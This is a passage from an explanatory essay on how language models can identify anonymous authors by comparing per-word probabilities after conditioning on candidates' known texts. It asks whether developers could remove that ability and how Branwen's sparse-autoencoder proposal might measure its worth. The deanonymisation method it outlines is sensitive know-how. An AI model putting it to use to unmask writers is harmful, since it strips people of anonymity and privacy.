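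### Can developers remove the ability itself?

The main argument against developers preventing this is that language models predict text better partly because they can tell writers apart. A known text helps a model predict another text partly because the two are of the same kind and partly because they have the same author, and LogProb depends on the help that comes from the shared author. If a developer trained a model to assign a text the same probability whichever person's writing came before it, LogProb would fail, but the model would also lose exactly that help in predicting text.

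Users would notice some of that loss. A model that ignored the author's style couldn't continue a novelist's draft in the same voice or write an email that sounds like the person sending it. Desai and colleagues' forgery test also suggests that the ability to recognise a writer is linked to the ability to imitate them. Among familiar Reddit users, at least one of Opus 5.5's forgeries fooled the model itself for 45% of those whose real comments it could identify, but for only 4% of those whose comments it couldn't. However, this test concerned writers the model remembered.

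Imitation is much less reliable when the model has to learn the style from samples in its input. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested models this way on the styles of ordinary people and found that they imitated news and emails fairly well but blogs and forum posts poorly. Yet LogProb did well at identifying bloggers. It needs far less adaptation than convincing imitation does, because a shift of about 2% in the probability of each word can decide between two candidates. To defeat LogProb, a developer would therefore have to suppress almost all of the model's adaptation to the author, not just make it a poor imitator.

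One reply is that a model could keep adapting to broad traits, such as British spelling or a formal tone, and stop adapting only to the traits that distinguish individuals. This might make its predictions only slightly worse. In the Vergès case, the model's loss on the disputed review was about 3 nats per word, and conditioning on one candidate's texts instead of the other's changed it by 0.019 nats per word, or 0.6%.

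Writers differ mainly in their combinations of broad traits. Suppose there are ten independent habits, each shared by half of all writers. No single habit would identify anyone, but only one writer in 1,024 would match the author of a given text on all ten. A model that adapted to each habit separately would still favour that author over nearly everyone else. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit how many traits the model could pick up from one text, which would also make its imitations more generic.

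Even if developers removed the ability from a model, it might return. Anyone with the weights could train the model further on ordinary documents, and because most of these have a single author, the training would reward relearning the ability. Nobody seems to have tried removing it or measured how quickly it would return.

### Measuring what author inference is worth

Gwern Branwen proposes a way to measure the size of the loss in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, where "truesight" means a model's ability to infer facts about a writer from their text. The proposal uses sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's internal state into a long list of numbers. Most of the numbers are zero, and many of the others correspond to a recognisable property, such as a mention of San Francisco.

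A researcher would run a person's writing on several topics through the model and keep the entries of its internal state that stay the same, as a summary of what the model has inferred about the author. The researcher would then hold the model's internal state to that summary while it predicted text by someone else. The
 drop in prediction quality would show how much the model's inferences about an author help it predict their text. Branwen gives a hypothetical result of about 0.01 bits per character on social media posts. Nobody seems to have carried out the measurement.

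A value of 0.01 bits per character would still matter for attribution. At six characters per word, including the space, it comes to about 0.04 nats per word, or 13 nats over a 320-word review, which is twice the gap in the Vergès case.

The experiment would need a control, because forcing a model's internal state can damage its predictions whatever values the researcher uses. Setting the state to the correct author's summary would show how much of the damage came from the interference alone. The choice of wrong author would also matter, since treating a teenager's post as a judge's would hurt prediction more than treating it as another teenager's.

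LogProb offers a simpler version that needs no autoencoder. A researcher could score each of many texts twice, once after another text by the same person and once after a stranger's text on a similar subject, then average the difference per character. This would measure only what the model learns about an author from one known text, but that is what an attacker with a list of candidates uses.

Branwen also suggests telling the model facts about the author and measuring how much of the lost accuracy this restores. Branwen predicts that age, sex, location and name would account for most of it, and tens of thousands of subtler traits for the rest. If so, removing just the subtler traits would reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. But it might not protect writers much. If those traits supplied a tenth of the 13 nats in the example, removing them would eliminate only 1.3 nats of evidence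 per review.
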